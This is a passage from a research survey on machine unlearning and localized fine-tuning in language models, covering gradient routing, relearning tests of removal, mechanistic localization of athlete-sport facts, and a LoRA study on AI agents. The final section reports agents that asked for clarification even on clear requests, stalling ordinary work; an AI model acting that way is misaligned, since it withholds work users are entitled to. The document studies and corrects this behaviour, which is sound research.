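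Developers don't have to search for the weights that hold a capability if they choose those weights before training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to confine a capability to chosen weights during training and then delete them. In a model with 28 million parameters, the removal withstood some retraining on 64 examples, but leaving the unwanted data out of training was more robust. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) improved the method and removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, with a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than data filtering achieved. Part of the advantage is that biology text not labeled as biology still mostly updates the chosen weights, whereas text that a filter misses can update the whole model.

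### Relearning as a test of removal

If accuracy rises after further training, the old knowledge may have survived unlearning, or the model may have learned it again. Giving the same training to a model that never saw the facts distinguishes the two cases. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on TOFU in *Distance Is Not Enough*. After RMU, the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 had an extraction strength of 0.054 on the facts to forget. One pass of training on all the data raised it to 0.755. The same training raised the score of the model that had never seen the facts only from 0.064 to 0.082, so nearly all of the rise after RMU came from knowledge that was still there.

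A model's failure to relearn is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the MLP weights of a 14-billion-parameter model and then trained it further. The noise barely lowered the model's accuracy on questions about cyberattacks (from 58.3% to 56.2%), so the fact that accuracy didn't recover is weak evidence of robust unlearning. A model may also resist relearning because it has become worse at learning in general. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that one model can relearn as little as another yet be much worse at learning new tasks. A convincing test therefore has to show that the facts were gone before the further training and that the model can still learn other things normally.

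Chen and colleagues also give a reason why location should matter for relearning. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight $W_{ij}$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the input the weight receives and $g_i$ is the gradient at the layer's output. If $x_j$ is zero on the new training data, training can't move the weight, so an edit made there will survive. The protection weakens if the attacker also has some of the forgotten data, which activates those inputs again.

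They used this idea to build a selector that favors weights whose inputs are more active on the facts to forget than on the facts to keep. Pruning then zeroes the weights the selector ranks highest. After the attack described above, the pruned 3-billion-parameter model had an extraction strength of 0.195, compared with 0.281 for NPO and 0.443 for an earlier pruning method. Its general utility score was 0.600, about the same as the earlier pruning method's 0.618 but lower than NPO's 0.664.

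The selector doesn't use the model's output, so its scores don't estimate any weight's effect on an answer. They could still be useful for unlearning because they predict which edits will last through later training.

Chen and colleagues also scored how closely different unlearning updates matched this pattern. Across 30 unlearned models, the score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of relearning, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights moved. Much of the score's correlation may reflect the difference between pruning and fine-tuning, since the score separates these two kinds of update sharply but ranks fine-tuning methods only coarsely.

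### Facts the model learned on its own

Without planted knowledge, researchers can only compare locations in a model and see where removal lasts longest. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and facts such as which sport an athlete plays. They compared causal tracing and attribution patching, which score components by their effect on the final answer, with a method for finding an earlier stage of the computation.

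In that earlier stage, which they call fact lookup, MLPs add information about the athlete to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations and chose the MLPs between layers 2 and 8, where accuracy rose quickly. For more varied facts, they first found the components that write the answer directly, then the MLPs that affect the answer most through those components. Attribution patching mostly favored later MLPs, and causal tracing did so in some of the models.

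They then fine-tuned only the selected components to make the model forget that certain athletes play basketball. The table shows accuracy on those athletes, both in the training format and on multiple-choice questions (lower is better), and accuracy on MMLU (higher is better).

| Components trained | Original format | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
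| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Everything | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Training the weights that attribution patching selected made the model stop answering "basketball" in the original format, but the model could still pick it out of four sports 76.7% of the time. Training the lookup layers reduced this to 11.0%. Training the whole model, without any localization, achieved 87% of that reduction, so the output-based selectors made removal worse than using no selector.

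The random components are a weak control because training them failed to remove the fact even in the original format. They were also trained with the learning rate tuned for causal tracing rather than one tuned for them. The editing experiments include a control that trains random MLPs, but this table does not.

In the editing experiments, the researchers trained the model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. When they trained the lookup layers, the new answer carried over to multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than with the other methods. For varied facts, training the lookup layers also did best on rephrased prompts, but training random components did better when the edits were made in several batches. Training the lookup layers had slightly smaller side effects on similar facts than the other methods. When the researchers changed every athlete in one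 sport to golf, most methods did about equally well.

For the relearning test, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at weights chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the removed knowledge, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. This is evidence against choosing weights by causal tracing. It is not strong evidence for choosing the lookup layers, because Guo and colleagues also describe the results for random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and unrestricted training as "competitive". Guessing among the three sports would also be right about a third of the time.

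The difference appeared in only one of the tasks. When all the athletes in a sport had the same new answer, the models relearned everything regardless of the method used, as expected, since the rule can be inferred from half of the athletes. For the varied facts, the models regained no more than 7% with any method.

Guo and colleagues also applied probes to the edited models. Probes in the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly after output-based edits. They did so least often after edits to the lookup layers. This difference follows partly from where the edits were made. A change in layer 20 cannot affect an activation in layer 5, so any knowledge that was readable there stays readable. For sports, they had also used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers. Even so, the result shows that output-based edits left usable information in the early layers,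 which helps explain why multiple-choice questions could still elicit it.

These findings don't count against attribution in general. Guo and colleagues' second method for finding lookup layers also measures causal effects, but on the components that extract the answer rather than on the answer alone. Attribution patching may have measured effects on the output accurately and still selected the wrong components, because a component that turns knowledge into words can have a large effect on the output without storing any of the knowledge.

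### Training one band of layers or all of them

Localized fine-tuning can also fail to change behavior even when the evidence for the location is strong. The AI agents in *Human Interventions as Labels* asked for clarification even when a request was clear. In five models, the researchers found a layer where steering turned 72% to 100% of these needless questions into actions. Steering in random directions, at a milder strength, almost never did.

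The next step was to make the correction permanent with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the weights. One version trained only a band of layers around the located site, and the other trained all layers on the same data. A run passed if the model needed at least 50% less correction from a simulated supervisor, still asked for clarification when a request really was ambiguous, and lost no more than 5 points on a test of general abilities. The table shows how many runs passed.

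| Model | Located band | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Training all layers passed 9 of 13 times, while training the located band passed 4 of 13. The located band's failures were often severe. Gemma stopped asking questions, even when the user's meaning was impossible to determine, and Mistral-Nemo stopped asking 51 to 92 of roughly 100 legitimate questions. On Qwen, by contrast, training all layers eliminated 11 to 14 legitimate questions in each run and made the model ask again after the user had already answered.

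Another experiment on gemma suggests that some bands of trainable layers were too narrow. With 3 layers, the model couldn't learn the corrections. With 8 to 12, it learned them as a blanket rule never to ask. It learned to act on clear requests and keep asking about ambiguous ones only when 18 of its 26 layers were trainable. The number of trainable layers can determine the result even when the band includes the right place. The study did not train equally narrow bands elsewhere in the models, so Qwen's success may also be due more to the small number of trainable layers than to their location.
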